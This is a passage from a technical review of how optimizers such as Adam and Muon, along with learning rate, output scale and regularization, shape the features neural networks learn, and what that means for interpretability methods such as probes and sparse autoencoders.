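They do not cancel while the predictions are wrong. Suppose the model gives A and C probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3. Averaged over the text, the SGD steps are +0.2 for A, 0 for B and −0.2 for C, which still add up to zero. Adam's division turns them into +0.26, 0 and −0.63, so the average embedding now moves against $h$. In a real vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, nearly all tokens are rare, like C. Adam therefore pushes most embeddings strongly against $h$, while the few common ones move less in the other direction. Since the last-layer vectors of different texts partly resemble each other, many of these pushes point the same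 way and add up.

Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk tested this explanation with a modified optimizer, Coupled Adam, which replaces the separate $\hat v_i$ of the embeddings with their average over the vocabulary. The steps then cancel again, as with SGD. The rest of the network still uses ordinary Adam. The table covers GPT-2-style models with 125 million parameters, trained on 10 billion tokens, and models with 2.6 billion parameters, trained on 210 billion. "Shift" is the length of the average embedding divided by the average length of an embedding. "Word similarity" is the correlation between the embeddings' cosine similarities and human ratings of word similarity.

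| Model | Optimizer for the embeddings | Loss | Shift | Word similarity | Correlation of embedding length with frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | Adam | 3.07 | 0.75 | 0.09 | −0.64 |
| 125M | SGD with momentum | 3.07 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| 125M | Coupled Adam | 3.03 | 0.02 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| 2.6B | Adam | 2.131 | 0.41 | 0.54 | −0.52 |
| 2.6B | Coupled Adam | 2.129 | 0.14 | 0.67 | 0.69 |

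The small Adam and SGD models have the same loss, so the shift clearly depends on the training recipe. The last column shows that common tokens have shorter embeddings than rare ones with ordinary Adam, but longer ones with the other two optimizers. This makes it risky to read meaning into the length of an embedding.

Some shift remains in the larger Coupled Adam model. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk suspect, but did not test, that this is because the model uses the same embeddings for input and output, while the derivation covers only their role in the output. Coupled Adam's effect on the loss is small and depends on the amount of data. When trained on 52 billion tokens instead of 210 billion, the 2.6-billion-parameter model had a loss of 2.273 with Coupled Adam and 2.257 with Adam.

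### What the shift does to cosine similarities

Adding the same vector $c$ to every output embedding shifts every score by the same amount, $c \cdot h$. A constant added to all scores does not affect the softmax output, so the model's predictions stay the same, but the cosine similarities between embeddings can change greatly. For example, the embedding $(1, 0)$ has cosine 0 with $(0, 1)$ and cosine −1 with $(-1, 0)$. Adding $(3, 3)$ to all three gives $(4, 3)$, $(3, 4)$ and $(2, 3)$, and the two cosines become 0.96 and 0.94, which makes unrelated and opposite tokens both look like near-synonyms.

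A high cosine between two embeddings of an Adam-trained model is therefore weak evidence that the model treats the tokens alike. Subtracting the average embedding before computing the cosine removes most of the problem. According to Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, Biś and colleagues found in 2021 that embeddings spread almost evenly in all directions after this subtraction. Part of the gap between 0.09 and 0.57 in the word-similarity scores above may come from computing cosines without it, and the main results do not include Adam embeddings with the average removed.

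Activations can also point in nearly the same direction. *Lost in State Space* (2026) reports an average cosine of about 0.99 between BERT's sentence vectors, and 0.9999 between the internal states of Mamba-130M, a language model that carries a running state instead of using attention. These are angles of about 8 degrees and 0.8 degrees, so any difference in meaning has to show up within a narrow range. These figures do not show whether the optimizer is responsible.

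### Strong features first, or all at once

Muon's effect on features comes from making the singular values of each update equal. The clearest account uses a linear network with two layers. Each feature in the data has a strength $s$, which measures how closely one input direction is linked to one output direction. Let $\sigma$ be the strength of that link in the network so far, starting close to zero. Under gradient descent with very small steps,

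$$\frac{d\sigma}{dt} = 2\sigma(s-\sigma)$$

The factor $\sigma$ appears because each layer's gradient contains the other layer's weights. Growth therefore compounds, and does so faster for larger $s$. Simplified Muon, without momentum, grows both layers at the same constant speed in every direction, so $\sigma = t^2$ until it reaches $s$.

Suppose the data contain a strong feature with $s = 4$ and a weak one with $s = 1$, and gradient descent starts with $\sigma = 0.0001$ for both. By time 1.9, the network has learned 99% of the strong feature and less than 1% of the weak one. It has learned half of the weak feature only by time 4.6. With simplified Muon, both features reach a strength of 1 at time 1. The weak feature is then fully learned, while the strong one is at a quarter of its final strength, which it reaches at time 2.

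Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, build on earlier proofs of these results. They say gradient descent has a simplicity bias because the network learns step by step, passing through simple solutions before it reaches complicated ones. Muon lacks this bias, and Adam probably lacks it too. When the weight matrices are diagonal, sign descent, the simplified form of Adam, follows exactly the same course as simplified Muon. Adam's course is much harder to derive for general matrices.

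Dragutinović and colleagues tested whether this carries over to nonlinear networks by training a small convolutional network on handwritten digits. They added one bright pixel to every training image, at a position that depended on the digit, so the network could identify the digit by either its shape or the pixel. They tested the network on images where the two conflicted, such as a 7 with the pixel for a 6. The network followed the shape more often than the pixel when trained with SGD, but followed the pixel more often when trained with Muon.

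Earlier work had argued that SGD's simplicity bias makes networks rely more on such shortcuts. In this experiment, whether SGD did so more than Muon depended on how bright the pixel was. With a faint pixel, the shape was the stronger feature, and SGD reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon on images without the pixel. With a bright pixel, the shortcut was the stronger feature, so SGD learned it first and Muon did better. The same reversal appeared when only 90% or 95% of the training images had the pixel.

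Dragutinović and colleagues also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from a network's activations. Probes on the last hidden layer predicted both the shape and the pixel perfectly, whichever optimizer had trained the network. Someone who used only probes would report that the SGD and Muon networks represent the same features. They would miss that the networks' outputs depend on those features to different degrees, which only experiments on the outputs can detect.

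### Whether attention heads share what they learn

The same reasoning applies to attention heads. In a simplified, linear form of attention, Dragutinović and colleagues proved under some assumptions that gradient descent trains one head at a time and simplified Muon trains all of them together. In a simulation with 20 heads and a task that needed only two, gradient descent activated two heads and left the rest near zero, while Muon activated all 20. A researcher counting the heads used in a computation would get very different counts for two networks trained on the same task with different optimizers.

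They suspected that heads trained together would each learn a piece of a task without finding what the pieces have in common. They tested this on a transformer with two layers, two heads per layer and no MLP blocks, which had to continue sequences that step around a circle of eight numbers. With a step of 3, for example, a sequence runs 1, 4, 7, 2, 5. The training data contained steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, but not −2. A network that has learned the general rule should also manage −2, since it has seen both directions for steps of 1 and 3.

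The SGD network predicted sequences with the unseen step of −2 almost as well as those with a step of 2. The Muon network learned all the training steps but did poorly on −2. In the SGD network, one head contributed more than the other, and the weights used few directions. The Muon network used its heads more evenly.

This result is fragile. The SGD network also failed on the unseen step when Dragutinović and colleagues changed the loss to cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, or added LayerNorm or MLP blocks. Adam and AdamW failed in the original setting, so the experiment does not show that Muon is worse than the optimizers it replaces. Splitting the task between heads cannot fully explain Muon's failure, because Muon also failed with only one head per layer.

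A simpler experiment gives cleaner evidence that the optimizer can determine whether a network learns shared structure. A linear network had to map four numbers to four fixed outputs. The numbers came from seven sources with different encodings, and the outputs went to seven destinations with different decoders. All 49 source-destination pairs passed through one hidden layer, but training covered only 14 of them. SGD and simplified Muon both fitted the training pairs perfectly. The SGD network also produced the right outputs for the other 35 pairs, and its hidden layer's weights used about four directions, as many as the task has. With simplified Muon, the hidden layer used many more directions, and the network did badly on the untrained pairs.

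### Robustness and transfer in larger networks

Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) judged Muon much more favourably in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*. They trained two image classifiers on ImageNet (the convolutional network ResNet-18 and the transformer ViT-S) and GPT-2-style language models with 124 and 354 million parameters. They gave each optimizer the same training budget and tuned its learning rate separately. They tested the models on damaged inputs, such as blurred or noisy images and misspelled text. To test transfer, they froze the image models and trained a new linear classifier on their features for other tasks, such as recognizing flowers or cars. They did not use SGD for the language models, where it works poorly.

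| Test | SGD | Adam | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, accuracy on damaged images | 31.9% | 28.5% | 32.2% |
| ViT-S, accuracy on damaged images | 49.2% | 54.1% | 55.8% |
| ViT-S, accuracy on flowers | 84.7% | 84.6% | 86.0% |
| ViT-S, accuracy on cars | 40.4% | 44.8% | 46.4% |
| GPT-2 (124M), perplexity on misspelled text | – | 39.7 | 37.9 |
| ViT-S, effective rank of activations | 3.4 | 1.9 | 6.9 |
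| GPT-2 (124M), effective rank of activations | – | 11.1 | 16.0 |

Muon did best throughout, but its lead was often one or two percentage points, and on ResNet-18 its lead over SGD was within the variation between seeds. Ruan and colleagues also fine-tuned the language models on three sets of instructions and answers, always with Adam. The Muon-trained models ended with lower perplexity on all three, but for the smaller model the differences were no larger than the variation between seeds.

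Effective rank estimates how many directions the activations use. If $q_i$ is the share of the total squared length that lies along the $i$-th singular direction, the effective rank is

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i q_i \log q_i\Big)$$

Four equally strong directions give an effective rank of 4, while two directions with shares of 90% and 10% give about 1.4. Ruan and colleagues interpret Muon's higher values as a sign of richer features, but the values may be higher partly because Muon produces a weaker direction common to all inputs. Their procedure does not subtract the average activation, so one large common direction can push the effective rank close to 1 whatever else the network represents. In the language models, massive activations at the first token could have the same effect. The difference was much smaller in the 354-million-parameter language model, where Muon had an effective rank of 29.7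 and Adam 28.3, with one run of each.

The weights show a similar pattern. *Monarch-Muon* (2026) compares language models whose weight matrices consist of smaller blocks and finds that the weaker singular values of the MLP weights stay larger with Muon than with AdamW. But Muon also reached a lower loss in that comparison. Ruan and colleagues likewise matched the training budget rather than the loss, so some of Muon's advantage in their tests may come from better-trained models.

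Their theory does compare optimizers at equal loss. It describes a linear classifier whose classes fall into groups, as golden retrievers and beagles both belong to the dogs. Every input has a component for its group, of strength $a$, and a component for its own class, of strength $b$. All $n$ classes in a group share the group component, so it forms the stronger direction in the data. After training, the classifier responds more strongly to differences between groups than to differences within them, by a ratio of

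$$\sqrt{1+\frac{a^2n}{b^2}}\ \text{ for Muon},\qquad 1+\frac{an}{b}\ \text{ for Adam}$$

With $a = b$ and eight classes per group, the ratio is 3 for Muon and 9 for Adam. Gradient descent also has a higher ratio than Muon until the loss is extremely small. At equal loss, a lower ratio gives a higher effective rank and a wider average margin, where the margin is the correct class's score minus the highest other score. Linear probe results in ViT-S matched this prediction, with an average last-layer margin of 3.29 for Muon, 3.13 for Adam and 2.74 for SGD.

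### Why the data decide which optimizer does better

In both Dragutinović's study and Ruan's, Muon gives weaker directions in the data more weight than SGD does. In Ruan and colleagues' model, it also gives them more weight than Adam does. Whether that helps depends on what the weaker directions contain. In the digit experiment with a faint pixel, the weaker feature was a shortcut that failed on new images. In the theory of Ruan and colleagues, the weaker directions distinguish one class from its neighbours, which is necessary for sorting flowers or cars.

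The tests also measure different things. To measure transfer, Ruan and colleagues trained a new classifier on the new task, which could use the helpful features and ignore the rest. Dragutinović and colleagues tested the network's own output with no further training. A network that represents both the digit's shape and the pixel could do very well on a transfer test and still give wrong answers when the two conflict. So a Muon-trained network can have more useful features but use them less well in producing its own output.

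A high effective rank is therefore neither good nor bad in itself. It accompanied better transfer in the ImageNet models, but memorization in the network with seven sources, where four directions were enough. For language models, the evidence from Ruan and colleagues carries more weight, because it comes from realistic training and compares Muon with Adam. The other study's main contrast is with SGD, which hardly anyone uses for language models, and SGD's advantage on the circle task disappeared when the transformer had ordinary components. But Ruan and colleagues did not test for shortcuts like the pixel, so we don't yet know whether large Muon-trained models rely on them more than Adam-trained ones.

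### The same error from different functions

Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026), in *Same Error, Different Function*, trained networks to predict how much a stock's price would fluctuate the next day from its fluctuations on the previous 100 days. To compare optimizers, they combined each of four architectures with SGD, Adam and Muon, tuned the learning rate and weight decay for each combination, and trained each combination 13 times. The trained models were almost equally accurate, and 59 of the 66 pairs of combinations showed no statistically significant difference in error.

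Cortesi and colleagues found that networks trained with different optimizers made different predictions. To rule out chance differences between runs, they trained the networks from the same starting weights, on the same data in the same order. In 11 of 12 comparisons, predictions from different optimizers were 1.3 to 7.8 times as far apart as predictions from repeated runs with one optimizer. The distance between predictions was 5% to 17% of the typical forecast error, while the errors differed by less than 0.7%.

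The optimizers also led to different explanations. Cortesi and colleagues used SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among its inputs, to estimate how much each past day contributed. The LSTM, a recurrent network, relied mostly on recent days when trained with Adam but gave considerable weight to a band of days further back when trained with Muon. An analyst with only one of these networks could easily mistake its pattern for a fact about the stock market.

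The one exception among the 12 comparisons was Adam against Muon on the transformer, where the predictions differed no more than those of repeated runs. This comparison is the closest to current language models. The choice of optimizer can also have an unusually large effect on which function is learned in this kind of forecasting, because the data are so noisy that many functions fit about equally well. Simple linear models did as well as the networks, and one linear model had the lowest error of all. Language models learn from much more informative data, which may leave less room for such differences, at least on common kinds of text.

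### The path the weights take

*Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training* (Xu, 2026) examines how the optimizer affects the movement of the weights during training. Xu trained a 51-million-parameter transformer with AdamW on children's stories and a small memory task, saving a checkpoint every 200 steps. In every layer, a single direction accounted for 78% to 81% of the squared distance from the starting weights, summed over all checkpoints. Gradients from single batches hardly pointed along this direction, but the accumulated updates did. Xu concluded that AdamW creates the direction by adding up small, consistent tendencies in the gradients.

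The main direction would also have accounted for about 81% ($8/\pi^2$) of the squared distance if the weights had moved at random, in independent steps of equal size. Each accumulated update would also have pointed partly along the main direction, with a cosine of up to about 0.2 for 50 updates, because that direction is itself a combination of the updates. The cosines with AdamW peaked at about 0.34, so there does seem to be some consistent drift, but much less than the percentage suggests.

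Xu's comparison with SGD shows that AdamW and SGD take differently shaped paths, but it does not connect those paths to particular features. Xu reports that the structure disappears when SGD replaces AdamW, but only the additional movement in other directions was missing. The SGD weights moved almost in a straight line, so one direction accounted for nearly 100% of their movement. SGD also trained far worse, ending with a loss of 5.1 where AdamW reached 1.6. Xu compared the paths at similar losses as well, but AdamW passed through that range within its first 200 steps, when training had barely started.

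### Sparse autoencoders on Muon-trained models

No published study seems to have compared sparse autoencoders on Muon-trained and Adam-trained models. The closest evidence comes from probes in the digit experiment and on the ImageNet and GPT-2 models, but probes only test for properties the researcher chose in advance. Sparse autoencoders could reveal whether Muon-trained models have additional features that nobody thought to look for. If Muon spreads activations over more directions, an autoencoder with a given dictionary size may reconstruct them less accurately.

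Weight decay could confound such a comparison. *Weight Decay Shapes Representation Geometry* describes sparse autoencoders trained on 64 small image transformers, which had been trained on traffic signs with varied settings. Weight decay affected the autoencoders more than any other setting. They kept reusing the same small set of features when it was below about 0.01 and found more varied ones when it was higher. Ruan and colleagues tuned weight decay separately for each optimizer in their ViT-S models, which is reasonable for comparing accuracy. But if the chosen values differ, sparse autoencoders trained on those models could differ because of weight decay rather than Muon.

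An autoencoder's loss may also be a poor measure of feature quality. In *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles* (2026), a small autoencoder reached nearly 50% lower loss with Adam than with SGD at the same learning rate, but probes on its features were about equally accurate (93.1% and 93.5%).

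## How learning rate and output scale change learned features

Even with the same optimizer, training can change a network's features substantially or leave them close to their random initialization. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, traced this difference to the scale of the network's output. If a large constant multiplies the output, tiny changes to the weights are enough to fit the data, so the features barely change. This is called lazy training, as opposed to rich training, in which the features change substantially.

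### Fitting the data without learning features

Take a two-layer network whose hidden neurons have input weights $w_j$ and output weights $v_j$, and multiply its output by a constant $\alpha$:

$$f(x) = \alpha\Big[\sum_j v_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x) - \sum_j v_j^{0}\,\sigma(w_j^{0}\cdot x)\Big]$$

Here $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero, and the superscript 0 marks the starting weights. Subtracting the second sum makes the output start at zero for every $\alpha$.

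*The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength* (Atanasov, Meterez and colleagues, 2024) analyses a model of this kind with a single weight. A slightly larger version with one hidden neuron shows what happens to a feature. The neuron has input weights $(1, 1)$ and output weight 1, and the only training example has input $(1, 0)$ and target 1. Gradient descent raises the first input weight and the output weight by equal amounts. The second input weight stays at 1 because its input is zero. The network fits the example when both moving weights reach $\sqrt{1 + 1/\alpha}$.

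| $\alpha$ | Neuron's final input weights | Angle to the training input (45° at the start) | Output on (1, 0) | Output on (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | (1.005, 1) | 44.9° | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | (1.41, 1) | 35.3° | 1 | 0.41 |
| 0.01 | (10.05, 1) | 5.7° | 1 | 0.09 |

All three networks fit the example perfectly. With $\alpha = 100$, the neuron still responds almost equally to both inputs, as it did before training. With $\alpha = 0.01$, it has become a detector for the first input, and the network gives a much smaller output on $(0, 1)$.

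For a general model $h$ with squared loss, Chizat and colleagues derived a condition for lazy training:

$$\kappa = \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\|\alpha h(w_0) - y^*\|\,\frac{\|D^2h(w_0)\|}{\|Dh(w_0)\|^2} \ll 1$$

The targets are $y^*$, and $Dh$ and $D^2h$ are the first and second derivatives of the model with respect to its weights, taken at the starting weights $w_0$. In the example, $\kappa = 1/(2\alpha)$, which is 0.005, 0.5 and 50 for the three rows. When the initial output is zero, the distance the weights move in a fixed training time shrinks in proportion to $1/\alpha$. At large $\alpha$, the network therefore behaves like a linear model built on its random starting features, and anyone looking for learned features would find mostly those random ones.

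Large starting weights can have the same effect as a large $\alpha$, so training can be lazy without anyone intending it. But Chizat and colleagues found that convolutional networks for image recognition performed worse as their training became lazier, which makes it unlikely that successful networks rely on lazy training.

Changing $\alpha$ also changes the speed of training, because $\alpha$ multiplies both the gradient and the effect of each weight change on the output. One step therefore changes the output in proportion to $\alpha^2$. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) explains delayed generalization as a late transition from lazy to rich training. It divides the learning rate by $\alpha^2$ so that early training is equally fast at every scale.

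### How rich training should be

Atanasov and colleagues varied the output scale $\alpha$ over ten orders of magnitude and searched for suitable learning rates at each value. They trained convolutional networks, vision transformers and other image networks with SGD, using only fresh data. The best learning rate was proportional to $1/\alpha^2$ for lazy networks but only to $\alpha^{-2/L}$ for very rich feed-forward networks with $L$ layers. For two layers, going from $\alpha = 1$ to $\alpha = 0.01$ therefore requires a learning rate about 100 times higher, rather than the 10,000 times given by the lazy scaling. The increase is smaller because the loss surface becomes more sharply curved as the weights grow.

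With these learning rates, lazy networks gave nearly the same outputs as one another, and so did rich networks by the end of training, but the outputs of lazy and rich networks differed. An interpretability finding may therefore hold across two rich networks with quite different output scales but fail in a lazy one. Very rich networks also began with a long plateau in the loss, during which the last hidden layer was already aligning with the task, so features can still be changing while the loss is flat.

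Richer networks matched or beat ordinary ones if they trained long enough. In *Over-Alignment vs Over-Fitting*, Yeom, Ha and Lee (2026) found that this did not hold for networks that see the same images repeatedly. They varied output scale and learning rate together, trained every network past 99% training accuracy, and found that an intermediate scale generalized best. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, one network reached 59.8% test accuracy at one sixteenth of the normal scale, against 53.6% at the normal scale. Accuracy fell at still smaller scales, which they attribute to neurons aligning too closely with directions in the training data early in training.

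Repeated data could plausibly explain the disagreement. Large language models are trained mostly on fresh text, which is closer to the setting of Atanasov and colleagues, but neither study trained a language model.

Rich training also tends to make features sparser, with fewer neurons active, which does not always help. *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks* (Petrini et al., 2022) compared lazy and rich training in fully connected networks, where every neuron receives every pixel as input, and found that the lazy networks classified images better. Stretching or shifting an image slightly usually doesn't change its class, but it changes the output more in a network with only a few distinct neurons.

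Dividing a classifier's scores by a temperature $T$ before the softmax also changes the output scale, and is the same as setting $\alpha = 1/T$. *Unpacking Softmax* (Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary image classifiers with similarly accurate ones whose scores started out smaller. In the table, rank is the number of directions the scores use. Depth is how far into the network a linear probe must be placed to do nearly as well as at the last layer. Transfer loss is the drop in probe accuracy on a different dataset from the best layer to the last.

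| Network and training data | Rank, normal → small scores | Depth, normal → small scores | Transfer loss, normal → small scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 9 → 9 | 100% → 67% | 29% → 54% |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | 99 → 72 | 100% → 68% | 16% → 51% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-1k | 947 → 128 | 100% → 78% | 5% → 22% |

When a network's initial scores are small, it must make them larger before it can lower the loss much. The quickest way is for successive layers to align their strongest directions, so that a signal grows at every layer. A few directions then dominate the rest. The rank figures probably exaggerate this effect somewhat, because the threshold for counting a direction usually depends on the strongest one.

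A statement such as "the class becomes readable only in the last layer" would be true only of the normal ResNets. Architectures also differ by default. VGG-19, an older convolutional network, starts with smaller scores than the ResNets, and under ordinary training it already resembled the small-score ResNets.

### Large steps limit how sharp the loss can be

A high learning rate limits which minima gradient descent can settle in. Along one direction, the loss near a minimum is approximately $\tfrac{1}{2}ax^2$, where $a$ is the curvature and $x$ is the displacement from the minimum. Gradient descent multiplies $x$ by $1 - \eta a$ at each step, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If $a = 20$, a learning rate of 0.09 gives a factor of −0.8, so $x$ flips sign and shrinks. A learning rate of 0.11 gives −1.2, so $x$ flips sign and grows without limit. In general, $x$ shrinks only if $a$ is below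 $2/\eta$.

In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) trained networks on the full dataset at every step and measured the sharpness of the loss, its largest curvature in any direction. Sharpness rose to about $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, and then stayed there. The loss went up and down from step to step but kept falling over longer periods. When they cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 in one run, sharpness immediately began to rise again from 200 and levelled off near 300. With almost infinitesimal steps, it rose from 6.3 to over 2,200 in a VGG network. The learning rate therefore acts as a regularizer by keeping training out of regions that are too sharp for its step size.

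Language models show similar behaviour. With Adam, one measures the curvature after rescaling each weight as Adam does, and Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature*, give the limit as

$$\Big(\frac{2}{\eta}-\lambda\Big)\,\frac{1+\beta_1}{1-\beta_1}$$

With $\eta = 0.001$, $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and weight decay $\lambda = 0.1$, the sharpness limit is about 38,000, and weight decay lowers it by about 2. In GPT-style models, sharpness fell while the learning rate warmed up, stayed near the limit while the rate was constant, and rose as the rate decayed. Kalra and colleagues also found that sharpness rose across the public checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B.

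*Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (Cai, Huang et al., 2026) studied models with up to 787 million parameters. Most checkpoints were at the edge of stability, but the effect disappeared with small batches or once the learning rate had decayed far enough. The sharpness of a finished model may therefore reflect the last part of its learning rate schedule more than its peak learning rate.

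It is less clear what sharpness implies for features. Cohen and colleagues say they are not claiming that flatter solutions generalize better, and did not know whether sharp and flat solutions differ in any important way. The two language-model studies concern curvature, so they show that the learning rate constrains training, but they don't show which features result.

### How gradient noise switches off neurons

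In *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features*, Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues (2022) attribute the effect of large steps on features to the noise in SGD, which comes from using a random batch at each step. With large steps, the weights bounce between the sides of a valley in the loss surface, and the training loss stays roughly constant. Because the noise is proportional to the remaining error, it stays strong during this phase.

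This noise tends to shrink weights that aren't needed to fit the data, because its effect on a weight is multiplicative. Suppose random steps multiply a weight by either 1.5 or 0.5, with equal probability. The average factor is 1, but one increase and one decrease together multiply the weight by 0.75. After ten of each, the weight has fallen to about 6% of its starting value. The gradient pushes the weight back up if the data require it, and otherwise the weight drifts toward zero.

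Earlier work proved a version of this for simple linear networks. Andriushchenko and colleagues conjecture that in networks with ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs, the noise favours neurons that are active on as few examples as possible. Large steps are not enough without noise, since full-batch gradient descent with large steps did not generally find the sparsest solution in their linear example.

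They used two measures of sparsity:

- The **feature sparsity coefficient** is the average share of a layer's neurons that are active and distinct. Two neurons count as one if their activations have a correlation of at least 0.95. A lower value means sparser features.
- The **rank of the Jacobian** counts the independent directions in a matrix that records how each example's output responds to each weight. They could compute it only for small networks.

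In DenseNets, a type of deep convolutional network, the coefficient near the output was typically 50–60% with small steps and 10–20% with large ones. A finding that a layer uses half its neurons for a typical image would therefore depend heavily on the learning rate. Test error on CIFAR-100, without momentum or data augmentation, also fell from 60% with small steps to 35% with large ones. The researchers leave open whether the sparser features cause the lower error. In related experiments with ResNets, small steps left the early and middle layers close to their random start, so part of the contrast may reflect the difference between lazy and rich training.

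A smaller experiment trained a network with ten neurons in each hidden layer to imitate one with two, using only 50 examples. All runs reached the same training loss, 0.001, which makes the comparison cleaner. The longer a run kept a large learning rate before lowering it, the fewer distinct neurons it used and the better it did on new examples. None of these experiments used weight decay, which could also have switched off neurons.

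The learning rate can also affect which features a network relies on. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained networks on data with a misleading shortcut, such as a digit's colour, that usually matched the correct answer. Networks trained with higher learning rates relied less on the shortcut, represented each input with fewer neurons, and lost less accuracy when the researchers removed some neurons.

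Their explanation is that large steps make the network's scores grow quickly, so it becomes confidently wrong on the few examples where the shortcut fails. Suppose there are two classes, the shortcut fails on 2.5% of examples, and the network follows it everywhere. If the correct and incorrect scores differ by 1, the failures contribute about 10% of the total loss. If the scores differ by 5, the failures contribute about 95% and dominate the gradient. The network must then learn the real feature or memorize the exceptions.

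Most of these networks reached 100% training accuracy, so undertraining does not easily explain the result. A Swin vision transformer trained with AdamW showed the same trends on photographs of faces, but it started from pre-trained weights. The result also complicates comparisons between optimizers. In Dragutinović and colleagues' digit experiment, networks trained with SGD and Muon differed in how much they relied on a bright pixel, and a different learning rate might change such a gap.

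### Rescaling what a sparse autoencoder sees

The scale of the vectors given to a sparse autoencoder also affects which features it recovers. In *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, Xiao and Wilson (2026) changed this scale without changing how the underlying network was trained. The readout is the last matrix of a network, which turns hidden activations into output scores. If it multiplies one hidden direction by 100 and another by 1, an error in the first direction adds 10,000 times as much to the squared error on the scores as an equal error in the second. An autoencoder trained on the scores therefore concentrates on the first direction.

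Xiao and Wilson measured the effect by generating artificial data from known features and calculating how closely the autoencoder's directions matched those features, with 1 as a perfect match. The condition number is the readout's largest scale factor divided by its smallest.

| Condition number | Match, trained on output scores | Match, scaling removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.913 | 0.913 |
| 3 | 0.855 | 0.913 |
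| 10 | 0.744 | 0.913 |
| 30 | 0.633 | 0.913 |
| 100 | 0.506 | 0.913 |

Both versions contain the same information, since each can be converted exactly into the other. Removing the scaling helped only because the features were sparse before the readout stretched them. When the researchers instead generated the features in the stretched space, training on the scores gave a match of 0.836, and removing the scaling lowered it to 0.482.

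The language-model tests used three frozen models with up to 0.6 billion parameters, so accuracy did not change. Removing the scaling improved the reconstruction of the unscaled activations in all 18 settings but worsened the reconstruction of the output scores in 17. Nobody knows these models' true features, so the tests cannot show which autoencoder found more of them. In every setting, single raw coordinates detected labels such as the emotion in a text better than the trained features did.

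The study therefore gives no evidence that a different training recipe changes a model's features. It does suggest that comparing recipes could be misleading, because autoencoders trained on the output scores could find different features when the readouts have different condition numbers, even if the hidden features are alike.

### Separating learning rate from training length

When steps are small, the weights depend mainly on training time, which is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. In the earlier example with a strong and a weak feature, gradient descent had learned almost none of the weak feature by time 1.9 and half of it by time 4.6. Two runs with the same number of steps would end at those two times if one learning rate were 2.4 times the other. A researcher comparing them might conclude that the lower rate produces fewer features, although a longer run at that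 rate would learn the same ones.

The effects of output scale and of autoencoder design can also depend on training length. Atanasov and colleagues found that very rich networks looked worse than moderately rich ones in short runs but not in long ones. When Xiao and Wilson trained one set of autoencoders for 1,000 passes over the data instead of 60, the gain in explained variance from removing the scaling shrank from 0.0198 to 0.0016.

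Training every network to nearly perfect accuracy, as Yeom and colleagues did, is fairer than giving each the same number of steps. But two networks can classify every training example correctly and still have very different losses. Language models see most of their text once and never fit it perfectly, so it is better to match them by their loss on held-out text.

Runs that compare learning rates should share the same architecture, starting weights, data order and batch size. Batch size matters because the noise in SGD depends on the learning rate divided by the batch size. AdamW shrinks weights by a fraction $\eta\lambda$ per step, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the weight decay coefficient, so a higher learning rate also means stronger weight decay per step unless $\lambda$ is lowered in proportion. The runs should all finish at the same low learning rate, since large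 steps keep the loss artificially high. A test of output scale needs a separately tuned learning rate for each scale.

A researcher can compare checkpoints with equal held-out loss and continue the run with the low learning rate to see whether the missing features appear later. Most evidence on sparsity and rank comes from small networks or vision networks, often without these controls. In language models, the effects of learning rate on outlier dimensions and attention sinks are better documented. The effect on sinks persisted when Gu and colleagues trained for more steps.

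## Superposition and neurons with several meanings under different regularizers

Experiments on small networks show that regularization, the length of training and even the random starting weights affect the amount of superposition, as well as the data and the network's width. The usual explanation is that superposition occurs because the network has more features to represent than dimensions, in which case the training recipe should matter little.

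### How a narrow layer stores extra features

The toy model of Elhage and colleagues takes a list of $n$ features as its input $x$. Each feature is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise has a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the features into $m$ hidden dimensions and then tries to reconstruct them:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

Column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction of feature $i$. The loss is the squared error, with more weight on more important features.

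Suppose the network has one hidden dimension for two features and gives them opposite directions, $W = (1, -1)$, with $b = 0$. If only the first feature is present, with value 0.8, then $h = 0.8$ and the output before the ReLU is $(0.8, -0.8)$. The ReLU sets the −0.8 to zero, so the reconstruction is perfect. If the second feature is also present, with value 0.5, then $h = 0.3$ and the output is $(0.3, 0)$, which is wrong for both. But if each feature is independently present 5% of the time, they occur together on only 0.25% of inputs. A network that reserved its one dimension for the first feature would miss the second on 5% of inputs. Without the ReLU, the −0.8 would be a large error, which is why a purely linear network gains nothing from representing more features than it has dimensions.

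Elhage and colleagues measured superposition by the number of dimensions per feature:

$$D^* = \frac{m}{\|W\|_F^2}$$

The denominator is the sum of all the squared weights. It roughly counts the represented features, because the direction of a represented feature has a length of about 1 and that of an ignored feature has a length of about 0. With 400 equally important features and 30 hidden dimensions, $D^*$ tended to stay at 1 or at 1/2 over a range of sparsities. At 1/2, the network stores about 60 features as 30 opposite pairs. A second formula gives the share of a dimension that belongs to a single feature:

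$$D_i = \frac{\|W_i\|^4}{\sum_j (W_i^\top W_j)^2}$$

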